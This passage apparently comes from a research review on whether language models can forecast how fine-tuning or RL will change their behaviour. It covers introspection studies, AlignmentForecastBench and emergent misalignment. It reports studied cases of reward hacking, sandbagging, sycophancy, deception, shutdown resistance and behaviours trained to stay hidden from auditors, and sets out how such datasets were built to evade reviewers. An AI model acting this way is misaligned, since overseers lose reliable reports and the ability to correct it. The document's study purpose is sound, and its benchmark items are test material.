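Both forecasters with real information have lower plain accuracy than always answering "no", which is useless. The overconfident one also has the worst Brier score, although its flags are as good as those in the last row. Skill measured against "nothing changes" can overstate how good a forecaster is, because a constant forecast of 22% already scores 0.22. Measured against that constant forecast, the last forecaster's skill is only 0.10.

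When the forecast is a rate instead of a probability, "nothing changes" means the rate after training equals the rate before. Suppose a forecaster had predicted 50% for harmful answers to maths-form requests, 20% for cheating on the short coding problems and 10% for egregious emergent misalignment. If the last outcome counts as zero, the forecaster's errors are 32, 18 and 10 points, compared with 74, 35 and 0 for "nothing changes". The forecaster's overall skill is 1 − 60/109, or 0.45, but it did worse than the baseline on emergent misalignment. Researchers should report each behaviour separately, because a large success on one can mask a false alarm on another when the results are averaged.

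Two sources of noise affect all these scores. Measured rates vary by chance, so even a perfect forecaster would miss them slightly. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the best score that this noise allows and compare each method with it. Cases from the same training run are also not independent. Chen and colleagues' 426 test questions come from only 27 combinations of model and dataset, and one odd run can affect up to 16 answers.

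### Controls for a claim of self-knowledge

To claim that a good score reflects privileged access, researchers need to compare the model with forecasters that lack it.

One control is to have a second model make the same forecasts from the same information. In the fairest version, each model forecasts both its own runs and the other's. Suppose model A has a Brier score of 0.15 on its own runs, where model B has 0.19, and 0.17 on B's runs, where B has 0.21. A is better by 0.04 in both cases, so its lead on its own runs reflects better forecasting in general rather than self-knowledge.

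The choice of second model matters too. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compares a model's judgement of its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness, with the judgement of other models that see the same prompt and text. A different model may do worse only because it learned different things, so *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) requires a model to outperform another with nearly identical internal knowledge. For an RL forecast, the second model could be a version of the same model from a slightly different training run.

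*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter standard that Song and colleagues proposed in 2025. The model must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Under this standard, a model's self-forecast might have to be more reliable than a forecast made by sampling a few rollouts and applying the log-odds equation. This comparison is more useful to a developer, who needs the best forecast for the money, but comparison with a near-identical model is a better test of privileged access.

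Researchers can also ask the same model the same question about "model X" instead of "you", keeping the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the rates before training. If the answers are equally accurate, researchers learn nothing extra from the first-person question. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) uses this control in experiments where researchers insert an artificial "thought" into a model's internal activity and ask whether the model notices. The rate of reported detection was often about as high for a fictional other model as for the model itself. This control has a weakness for RL forecasts, because a model might recognise itself in the description of model X and use whatever self-knowledge it has in both versions.

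A third control forecasts the result by averaging the results of other models, without using the model under test. The character-trained versions of gpt-oss-20b reached an average of 60% after the maths recipe. As a forecast for the original model, that figure would have missed the true value by 22 points, compared with 74 for "nothing changes". A self-forecast of 65% would look impressive compared with "nothing changes", but much less so compared with this average. However, the average is available only after someone has trained the other models with the same recipe, so a less accurate self-forecast could still be useful for a new recipe.

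The average also indicates how much there is for self-knowledge to explain. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of the variation in behaviour as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. With r = 0.8 and c = 0.9, the share is 21%. If nearly all models respond to a recipe in the same way, the share is close to zero, and a self-forecaster that does no better than the average has not failed a real test of self-knowledge.

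## Checking whether the model knows its present behaviour

A self-forecast combines an estimate of how the model behaves now with an estimate of how the run will change that behaviour. In the worked example, the exploit starts in 2% of rollouts and takes about 32 updates to reach 10%. A model that put its present exploit rate at 1%, and got everything else right, would forecast about 69 updates. If it put the rate at zero, it would forecast no change, because the change in the log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the exploit rate.

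Developers can avoid part of this problem by putting measured rates in the prompt. Self-knowledge matters more for behaviours that nobody has measured, so a model that can't predict its present behaviour will probably be poor at forecasting unexpected changes in it. Accurate self-knowledge may still not be enough, because the model could be wrong about the scorer, the training settings or how training affects its behaviour on other prompts.

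### Predicting single answers

Much of the current work builds on an experiment in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed a model a prompt and asked it to predict a property of the answer it would give, such as the second character or whether it would favour the more wealth-seeking option. They asked about a property because the model could predict its whole answer by just answering the prompt. The model had to make its prediction without written reasoning. The researchers then ran the prompt separately and compared the answer with the prediction.

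Untrained models did about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on datasets outside the training set rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

That rise alone doesn't show privileged access, because any model might learn the same patterns from the same examples. Binder and colleagues therefore trained other models on those examples too. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, reached 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama reached 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data couldn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about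 35% after 10,000 examples.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on the effects of training. They took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning data included no questions about the model itself. On prompts where the behaviour had changed, the model's self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. But the researchers asked for these predictions after the fine-tuning, when the weights already contained the change.

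Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would answer and then extracting the property it was asked about. This would explain why the predictions followed the new behaviour. It would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since long answers are hard to work out in one step. If this suggestion is right, the skill is of limited use for forecasting the effects of training, because a model can simulate itself only with its current weights, not the ones it will have afterwards.

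The advantage also disappeared in predicting whether a model would switch its answer when a user hinted at another one or asked "Are you sure?", a behaviour that overseers care about. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%.

### The dispute over privileged access

The advantage in the 2024 experiment might only reflect how different Llama and GPT-4o are. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* tested this explanation on 21 open models without extra training. For pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature, the researchers recorded which sentence each model gave the higher probability, and separately asked the model which sentence was better English. They checked how well one model's stated answers tracked another model's probabilities.

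The more similar two models were, the better the match. Some pairs were the same model trained from different random starting points. If models had privileged access, each model in such a pair should have tracked its own probabilities better than the other's. The researchers found no such advantage once they accounted for similarity. A second experiment, on word prediction, also gave no evidence of privileged access.

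This weakens the case for privileged access but doesn't refute the 2024 result. Binder and colleagues also found that models predict themselves badly without training in self-prediction, and their claim was only about models that had this training. But they didn't compare those models with nearly identical ones, so similarity could still explain some of the advantage.

One reply accepts much of the objection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models predict themselves better than they predict others because each has access to its own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't show explicit awareness of their own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* similarly argues that self-simulation would count as privileged access, but that a model could do it without representing anything about its own internal states. Developers who want a forecast can leave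 open whether models are aware of their own processing.

Newer evidence also suggests that models have an advantage in predicting themselves. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without training them to predict themselves. One task was to predict a particular word in the coming answer, and another was to identify which of five similar questions had produced a given answer. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). In the task most like a forecast, GPT-5.2 had to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to those later choices than its immediate answers were. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help other models predict that behaviour more than a different model's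 explanations do, even when the different model is stronger.

Neither study compared a model with a near-twin, so the objection about similarity applies to both. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but the favourable conditions have mostly been short answers to a single prompt, whereas RL forecasts concern how often a model does something across many prompts.

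### Predicting tendencies

Blandfort and Pawar tested this kind of knowledge with nine evaluations. They divided each evaluation into conditions, such as the school subjects in a test of sycophancy, and measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each condition. The sycophancy rate, for example, was how often the model gave up a correct answer under pushback. They then asked the models to predict these rates and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. The study covered six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without reasoning.

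| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, given its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A fixed outside model, given the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
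| The model about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' answers improved when they had more information, but not when they were asked about themselves. Even with the exact test questions, their answers matched their own behaviour barely better (0.27) than other models' behaviour (0.25). The larger models showed no detectable gain in self-knowledge, although the uncertainty was too wide to rule out a small one.

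How much this counts against self-knowledge depends on how much of a model's behaviour is specific to that model. On reward hacking, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 10% of the reliable variation was model-specific, and the average behaviour of other models correlated 0.89 with the target's. On tests of whether an agent follows a company's policies, the model-specific share was as high as 97%, but the models still predicted themselves poorly. The models saw only the opening state of these long interactions, so part of the difficulty may be predicting how an interaction unfolds.

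Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted rates are too high or too low overall. For harmful behaviours, first-person reports based on a description averaged 15 percentage points below the same model's reports about AI agents in general. In the sycophancy test, Llama-3.3-70B put its own rate at 0% for every subject, which would make a forecast based on the log-odds equation useless. Asking which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour, instead of asking for a rate, raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.22.

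After Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that the other models' behaviour could predict, self-predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the target's behaviour. The remaining correlation could come from real knowledge of the model's own quirks, or from a general reading of the questions that the other models' behaviour happened not to reflect.

### Training a model to predict itself

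Models are bad at predicting their own behaviour without training, so researchers have tried to teach them. *Would this change your answer?* uses an AI investigator to find odd behaviours in real conversations and trace their causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min", and when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts. Such cases are turned into training questions in which the model has to say whether the edit would change its answer.

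Training on these questions generalised to new kinds of prompts. The trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that saw the same conversation but had not been trained on the target. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were also each trained on data about their own behaviour and, separately, on data about the other's. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own, so *Would this change your answer?* reports no evidence of privileged access.

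Zeng and colleagues asked models to make nine kinds of predictions about themselves, including whether an edit to the prompt would change their answer, how likely they were to be correct, and how often some feature would appear in their output. Even strong models made simple mistakes. Adding a short misleading statement to a maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in 9 of 10 attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10. Both models could see the original and edited prompts, but predicted that their answers would stay the same.

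The researchers then used RL to improve these predictions, rewarding those that matched the model's measured behaviour. Average skill rose in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and training on one kind of question often helped with others. SFT on the same data did not transfer between kinds of question in this way. But Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, and in some comparisons, but not all, a model predicted itself better than its counterpart did. Zeng and colleagues therefore decline to call the improvement introspection. They think general ability matters at least as much as whether the behaviour is the model's own.

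Training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour and then measured it again. One of the records covered each model's tendency to agree, which shifted by 0.27 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.12 for Qwen2.5-72B, 0.05 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.04 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All four models predicted this tendency better than before. But the correlation between Llama's predictions and its behaviour differed by about 0.2 depending on whether the behaviour was measured before or after fine-tuning. For Gemma, whose behaviour had shifted little, the difference was less than 0.01. They conclude that the trained Llama partly describes its behaviour from before the fine-tuning. They call this a fixed-point problem, because each round of training changes the behaviour that the next round would have to teach.

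As another side effect, the fine-tuning made Gemma's behaviour more typical, which could be mistaken for self-knowledge. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But because Gemma had become more typical, the average of other models also predicted its behaviour better, by 0.12, without any questions to Gemma. That leaves a gain of about 0.29 that might be specific to Gemma.

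Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the 2024 training on single answers. Llama's accuracy on new categories of question rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, a larger gain than GPT-4o's in the original study. Its ability to report its own tendencies barely changed (the correlation was 0.18 before training and 0.19 after). Three other models showed the same pattern. Blandfort and Pawar tentatively suggest that the next answer to a prompt is already present in the computation that produces it, so training only has to connect that information to the report, whereas a rate across many situations doesn't appear in any one computation, so the model has to memorise it. If this is right, success at predicting single answers is little evidence that a model could supply the rates a forecast needs.

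A model whose behaviour has drifted can sometimes still describe its present behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to explain whether its answer would change without some cue in the prompt, such as a hint from the user. All the training labels described the original model. Its behaviour drifted a little during training, despite a penalty for such changes. Where the old labels and the new behaviour disagreed, the explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints in exam questions, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

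Guo and colleagues also found that the explanations continued to track the model's behaviour while other training changed it, without any new labels. During an RL run, such a model might be able to describe its current behaviour at each checkpoint. This could warn developers early, although the model would be describing changes after they happened rather than predicting them.

For a forecast made before a run, developers could avoid the drift by training an adapter for self-prediction. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that they can attach to a model and later remove. The original model would then go into the RL run unchanged. But the forecaster would be a slightly altered copy, so it would have to predict the original's behaviour rather than its own.

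### Describing what training has already done

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an adapter to make models report behaviours they had learned in earlier training. They first fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each to have a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained one adapter across all the copies, so that each copy with the adapter attached would describe its own behaviour when asked.

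The adapter also worked on models it was not trained on. AuditBench is a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they were further trained not to disclose. Given ten guesses per model, an AI investigator identified the behaviour in 59% of cases with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. Another test used a model with 52 habits that exploit the biases of a reward model (an AI scorer used in RL). The model reported 16 of these habits with the adapter and 2 without it. It never reported that the aim of the habits was to score well with the reward model.

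The adapter gives many false alarms, as it tends to describe behaviours from its training even when a model has none of them. It also reports a behaviour less often if the behaviour was already present in the model on which the researchers trained the adapter. In that case 8–10% of answers reported it, compared with 22–26% when the researchers added the behaviour later. This is a drawback for forecasting, where the subject is the starting model. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that their method produces introspection in the strict sense used by Binder and colleagues.

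Developers usually worry about effects that nobody put there on purpose. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from the public site Hugging Face, whose training was not necessarily related to safety. They gave each model and its original version 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and another language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it complied. For each category,

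shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before.

The researchers gave each shift one of five labels, from "substantially safer" to "substantially riskier", and trained adapters to report that label. Their own adapter design processes the output of the original weights separately from the change fine-tuning made to that output.

| Test of the new adapter | Model family | Correct direction (safer, unchanged or riskier) | Always giving the most common training label |
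|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B | 73% | 65% |
| New models, familiar categories | Gemma3-12B | 61% | 54% |
| New models, new categories | Qwen3-14B | 56% | 48% |
| New models, new categories | Gemma3-12B | 52% | 51% |

The adapter did better than the constant guess, though only slightly for Gemma on new categories. Without an adapter, the fine-tuned models did much worse than the constant guess. A simple classifier that used the models' internal states as input did about as well as the adapters and sometimes better, so an accurate report doesn't necessarily reflect a special ability of the model to examine itself.

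The model makes each of these reports after the change is in its weights, so none of them is a forecast. An adapter's training does not teach a model to infer a change from a training recipe.

The measurements behind the reports could still help train or test a forecaster. Suppose that fine-tuning raises a model's average score on cyberattack requests from 1.6 to 2.1. Yoshida and colleagues would use the shift of 0.5 as the correct answer when asking the fine-tuned model, "How did your behaviour change?" The same number could also be the correct answer when giving the original model a description of the planned training and asking, "How will this run change your behaviour?" Chen and colleagues built their self-forecasting questions for SFT from similar measurements.

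The adapters' written reports would make poor labels, because a forecaster trained on them would learn to predict the false alarms too. They could be more useful for choosing which behaviours to forecast. If an adapter reports a habit that nobody had thought to test, developers can measure it in the models from before and after the run, and include it in the next round of forecasts. For RL, the main obstacle is getting enough examples. Yoshida and colleagues could download 213 finished models, whereas each RL example needs a recorded training recipe, the starting model and the result of a full run.

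## Asking the model what fine-tuning will do to it

Supervised fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can run it many times and check forecasts for each run. Chen and colleagues did this on a large scale, and had some models forecast the results of their own fine-tuning. These self-forecasts were no better than guessing. Models may not know how training would change them, or these models may just have been poor forecasters in a test that gave them little chance to use what they knew.

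### The benchmark

Chen and colleagues' AlignmentForecastBench has more than 5,000 questions, each about one model, one fine-tuning dataset and one failure mode (a kind of bad behaviour). The 17 models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Qwen3.6-27B. The 16 failure modes include sycophancy, deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

Ten of the 32 datasets each contain 1,000 answers that show one failure mode in one subject. In the sycophancy dataset, an assistant praises flawed business plans. In the sandbagging dataset, it plays down its abilities and gives shallow help with code. GPT-4o drafted these answers, and GPT-5 kept only those that showed the failure without being blatant enough for a safety reviewer to flag. Six more datasets contain accurate answers about subjects such as astronomy and law. The remaining 16 datasets come from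 two public collections of training conversations, and most have flawed answers mixed in at rates of 10% to 50%.

Each failure mode has 200 multiple-choice questions with exactly one misaligned option. In one sycophancy question, a user asks whether putting all their savings into high-risk investments is a smart move, and the misaligned option is to tell them their instinct is right. Chen and colleagues discarded any question on which one of three frontier models chose the misaligned option more than 20% of the time, because that suggested the question was ambiguous. The model answers every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after.

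A failure mode counts as having emerged only if its rate rises consistently across the 200 questions and the average rise exceeds the floor set by harmless fine-tuning. The researchers check consistency with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the change in each question's rate (p < 0.05). They chose the floor's multiplier separately for each model, so that on average no more than 5% of the results from held-out harmless runs would exceed the floor. Suppose a model picks the misaligned option 3% of the time before fine-tuning and 7% after, and the floor is 2 points. The 4-point rise exceeds the floor, so it counts if many questions contributed to it, but it may fail the consistency test if it came from a handful.

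A developer will often have results for older models and want a forecast for a stronger new one. To imitate this, Chen and colleagues held out nine datasets and the five most capable models for the test: Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-4.1, Nemotron-3 Super and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each of the 426 test questions pairs a held-out model with a held-out dataset, and the failure emerged in 95 of them.

### How well the forecasters did

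All forecasters received a definition of the failure mode with ten sample questions, a preview or audit of the dataset, the model's failure rates before fine-tuning, and written descriptions of the model and the two conditions. For the self-forecasts, Chen and colleagues sent the standard prompt to the model whose behaviour was being forecast instead of to an outside model.

| Forecaster | Extra help | AUROC |
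|---|---|---|
| The model to be fine-tuned | None | 0.448 |
| 17 frontier models | None | 0.48–0.65 |
| Inkling, an open model | None | 0.553 |
| Inkling | Training on its own successful reasoning about past cases | 0.542 |
| Inkling | Training on the outcomes of past cases | 0.682 |
| How often the failure mode emerged in past runs | (No language model involved) | 0.713 |
| Three frontier models | Results of weaker models fine-tuned on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
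| GPT-5.6 Sol | The decomposed forecaster's four signals | 0.785 |
| Decomposed forecaster | A formula fitted to past cases | 0.801 |

Without help, the frontier models did about as well as guessing. When Chen and colleagues turned the probabilities into yes-or-no answers and balanced the two kinds of case, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%. More training examples in the prompt didn't fix this. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 100 examples and slightly worse with 200 or 350. Results from other models helped much more, and most of that gain came from the first model added.

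A forecaster that ignored the dataset and based its predictions only on how often each failure mode had emerged in the past would have beaten every frontier model working without help, because some failures are much more common than others after fine-tuning. But this forecaster gives every dataset the same probability of causing a given failure, so its AUROC within a single failure mode is exactly 0.5. It could not help a developer who is worried about sycophancy choose between two datasets.

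The language models look worse by Brier score than by AUROC. The failure emerged in 24.6% of the training cases, and a constant forecast of 24.6% would have scored 0.174 on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, with the four signals in its prompt, ranked cases almost as well as the decomposed forecaster, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the constant forecast's. The decomposed forecaster scored 0.134.

Inkling's results are only weak evidence that reasoning about a forecast doesn't help, because the comparison was uneven. Chen and colleagues had Inkling reason about each past case and kept the reasoning only if it led to a reasonably accurate forecast. Inkling tended to forecast no change, so it produced usable reasoning for 87% of the cases where no failure emerged but only 34% of the cases where one did. Training on that selection taught it to underestimate the frequency of failures by about half.

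### What the best forecaster relies on

The decomposed forecaster splits the problem into four signals, all available before fine-tuning:

- α, how often the failure mode emerged in past fine-tuning runs
- γ, how coherently the dataset pushes towards this particular failure mode
- B, the highest γ that the dataset receives for any failure mode, which serves as a measure of how broadly it pushes towards misbehaviour
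- b, how often the model already chooses the misaligned option.

To get γ, an AI auditor searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any bad patterns and how common they are. A second language model then reads the report and some raw examples, and gives the score. After rescaling each signal to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, Chen and colleagues fitted this formula:

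log-odds of emergence = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b.

The forecast is 12% when all four signals are at their averages. It rises to 48% if γ and B are both one standard deviation higher, and to 71% if the failure mode is also one standard deviation more common than average. Raising only the model's current failure rate by one standard deviation lowers the forecast from 12% to 10%.

The minus sign on γ is a side effect of using two signals that are almost the same (their correlation is 0.97). It doesn't mean that pushing towards a failure makes it less likely. In comparable versions fitted without the validation data, leaving out γ changed the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.802. Leaving out both γ and B, so that the forecaster never uses the dataset, lowered it to 0.736.

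For a fixed dataset and failure mode, three of the four signals are the same for every model. Only b differs between models, and its contribution is so small that it may be noise. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their system as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. A forecaster that accounted for how a particular model responds to training could add the model-specific information this system lacks.

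### Using the signals to clean a dataset

A forecaster that can tell a dataset is risky might also help find the examples responsible. Chen and colleagues tested this on a mixture of 500 harmless examples, 250 examples of sycophantic business advice and 250 of sandbagged coding help. A language model that classified the examples one by one found only 2% of the sandbagging. It found 9% after the researchers removed wording from its instructions that favoured other failures, and 21% when they added the forecaster's findings.

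They then used the method on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public training collection that had already passed content moderation, and removed 244. For all four models tested, fine-tuning on the remaining 756 increased misaligned multiple-choice answers less than fine-tuning on all 1,000 did. The difference was 1.13 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.26 for the others. Removing 244 conversations at random worked less well than the method for Qwen3.5-4B and Nemotron, but better for GPT-4.1.

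It is unclear whether filtering helps in open-ended conversations. An AI auditor held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1, and a judge rated from 1 to 10 how concerning the model's behaviour was. The average was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after fine-tuning on the full set and 2.91 after fine-tuning on the filtered set. The last two are too close to distinguish. In shorter audits of up to 10 turns, the filtered version showed no advantage. UltraChat may have contained too little harmful material for filtering to matter. When the researchers made 10% of the data sycophantic, filtering reduced the added misalignment on the multiple-choice test by 26% for one model and 59% for another.

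### How to read the self-forecasting result

An AUROC of 0.448 is too close to chance (0.5) to show that models are systematically wrong about themselves. If the 426 questions were independent, the AUROC of random guesses would have a standard error of about 0.034, so the result is only about one and a half standard errors below chance. The questions share models and datasets, so the real uncertainty is larger.

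Chen and colleagues caution that the result may reflect only weak forecasting, since most of the stronger outside models also did poorly. A model could have accurate knowledge of its own tendencies and still lack the skill to turn that knowledge and 100 training examples into a probability.

Several features of the test would also have made self-knowledge hard to use. The standard prompt refers to "the target model", so a model might have answered as if the question were about another model. It had to reply with only a percentage, so a model without private reasoning could not work through the question first. The prompt also included the model's measured failure rates, so the model did not need to know its present behaviour, which models do badly. Self-knowledge could then help only with the harder task of predicting how the model's weights would respond to the data.

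The pooled score has another problem, because it ranks forecasts from five forecasters against each other. Suppose GPT-4.1 gives 30% to a failure that emerges in it, and Qwen3.5-9B gives 50% to one that doesn't emerge in Qwen. The pooled AUROC counts this as a mistake, even if each model ranks its own cases perfectly. This affects a single outside forecaster less, because the same forecaster answers all the questions. Computing the AUROC separately for each model would remove the problem.

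The labels also limit the conclusion. A model that correctly expected to become more flattering in long conversations would get no credit unless its choices in the multiple-choice test changed too. Excluding fine-tuning on the harmless question-and-answer sets, 15% of the failures that emerged involved an average rise of less than one percentage point. The labels aren't meaningless, since the decomposed forecaster's AUROC stays between 0.79 and 0.83 when Chen and colleagues relabel or remove such small effects. But a model predicting how training would change its character might reasonably ignore changes of that size. Each run also used only 1,000 examples, so the result may not hold for larger runs.

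A fairer test of self-knowledge would apply the cross-forecasting control described earlier, with each of the five models forecasting the fine-tuning of all five. The outcomes already exist, so this would need new prompts but no new fine-tuning. The test would be stricter if it compared forecasts for the same dataset and failure mode, because a forecaster could then gain nothing by interpreting the data well. If, without practice, the models forecast their own outcomes no better than other models did, researchers could train them to forecast, as Binder and colleagues did for present behaviour.

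Fine-tuning outcomes probably vary in ways that self-knowledge could help a model predict. Chen and colleagues attributed 8% of the variation in their training cases to the failure mode, 33% to the dataset and 19% to the model. The remaining 40% came from combinations of model and dataset and from noise in the labels. An outsider who reads only the dataset can't predict the parts that depend on the model. It is unknown how much of the 40% is noise.

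### Side effects that readers don't expect

A careful reader of the data can see most of the flaws in AlignmentForecastBench. But after the release of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that an ordinary-looking dataset for business skills had made the model more dishonest. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* as a reason to study datasets whose effects a reader wouldn't expect. Earlier work had produced only a few dozen examples, so they built a system to search for more.

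One version of the search begins with short descriptions of possible datasets. A language model writes about 150 examples from each description, and the system fine-tunes a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on them and measures a target behaviour such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. It keeps the descriptions whose datasets produce the behaviour, look natural and don't reveal the effect to AI readers, then makes small changes to those descriptions and repeats. Ye and colleagues used this and three other methods to find 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours. One contains answers to everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model fine-tuned on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

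Twenty-five machine-learning researchers read some of the datasets and chose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Four failed an attention check and were excluded. The other 21 were right 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. Random answers would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets caused several behaviours. But 67% of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so always choosing that answer would have beaten the researchers, with a score of about 67%. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, the researchers 21% and random choice 12.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than the researchers at this task, but larger language models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

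GPT-5.6 Sol did much better here than on AlignmentForecastBench, but the tasks are different. In the study by Ye and colleagues, the forecaster is told that the dataset has at least one of eight effects and has to predict which. In AlignmentForecastBench, it has to predict whether an effect will occur and exceed an undisclosed threshold. Developers usually face the second problem, and they also have no list of behaviours to consider.

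Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned five other models on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets produced the target behaviour in all five. This suggests that the effects depend mostly on the data, which favours outside forecasters. But the share was 84% for datasets whose effect all three AI readers had predicted and 53% for those whose effect none had predicted. The effects that are hardest to predict from the data thus seem to vary more between models, so self-knowledge could be most useful for predicting those effects. Part of the difference may be chance, because some datasets did not produce their effect when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning.

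### Is emergent misalignment predictable?

Emergent misalignment is a natural target for forecasts, because researchers discovered it by accident and the link between insecure code and bad life advice is hard to guess. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that it follows a pattern visible before training. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and asked them 822 varied questions that a model could answer harmfully.

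After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to questions that were closer to the training data, as measured by the original model's internal activity. The rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the pattern isn't explained by some questions getting worse answers from any model.

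The format of the data mattered as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises in which a function returns the same advice, and turned insecure code into conversations in which a user asks for advice. Advice produced more misalignment than code with the same content, and the change in format reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. A forecaster told that a dataset contains "bad medical advice" therefore also needs to know its format.

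These findings don't fit well with the theory that fine-tuning gives the model a generally bad character. Chen and colleagues rely on that theory for their signal B, which predicts how many failure modes will emerge (correlation 0.79). Li and colleagues reject it because harmfulness falls with distance from the training data. Both results could hold if the failure modes in AlignmentForecastBench are fairly close to one another, which is plausible because its multiple-choice questions all concern an assistant advising or helping a user. A forecaster that learned from those questions might then overestimate how far bad behaviour will spread to other settings.

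### Why examples in the prompt are a poor forecast

Another way to get a self-forecast is to show the model some of the training examples and then ask it a test question, without mentioning forecasts. Its answer serves as a prediction of what it would say after fine-tuning. This method uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt.

In-context learning predicts the effect of fine-tuning fairly well when the test question resembles the examples. A model shown several labelled customer reviews will usually label the next one in the same way, as it would after fine-tuning on those reviews. But the method often fails when the question is about something else. For example, emergent misalignment appears after fine-tuning on insecure code, but not when the same kind of code is only in the prompt.

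The likely reason is that only fine-tuning changes the weights, which the model uses for all its answers, so training it to write insecure code can also worsen its moral advice. When the coding examples are only in the prompt, the model can treat a moral question as a new task to which they don't apply. Li and colleagues found a related difference. In their fine-tuned models, harmfulness declined with distance from the fine-tuning data, but it did not when they prompted a model to adopt an evil persona.

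### Training a model to forecast its own fine-tuning

Tianyi Qiu tried to close this gap in a project for the Anthropic Fellows Program, with Alex Cloud and Fabien Roger as mentors. Instead of accepting the model's first answer to the examples, Qiu trained it to give the answer that it would have given after fine-tuning. One training step works as follows:

1. Choose two subjects, such as career advice and financial advice.
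2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on slightly harmful career advice, and ask the copy a financial question, such as how much to invest. The copy might reply that the user should put everything into the stock market.
3. Show the original model some of the career examples and ask it the same financial question. It might refuse to give unethical advice.
4. Adjust the original model's weights to make the copy's answer more likely.

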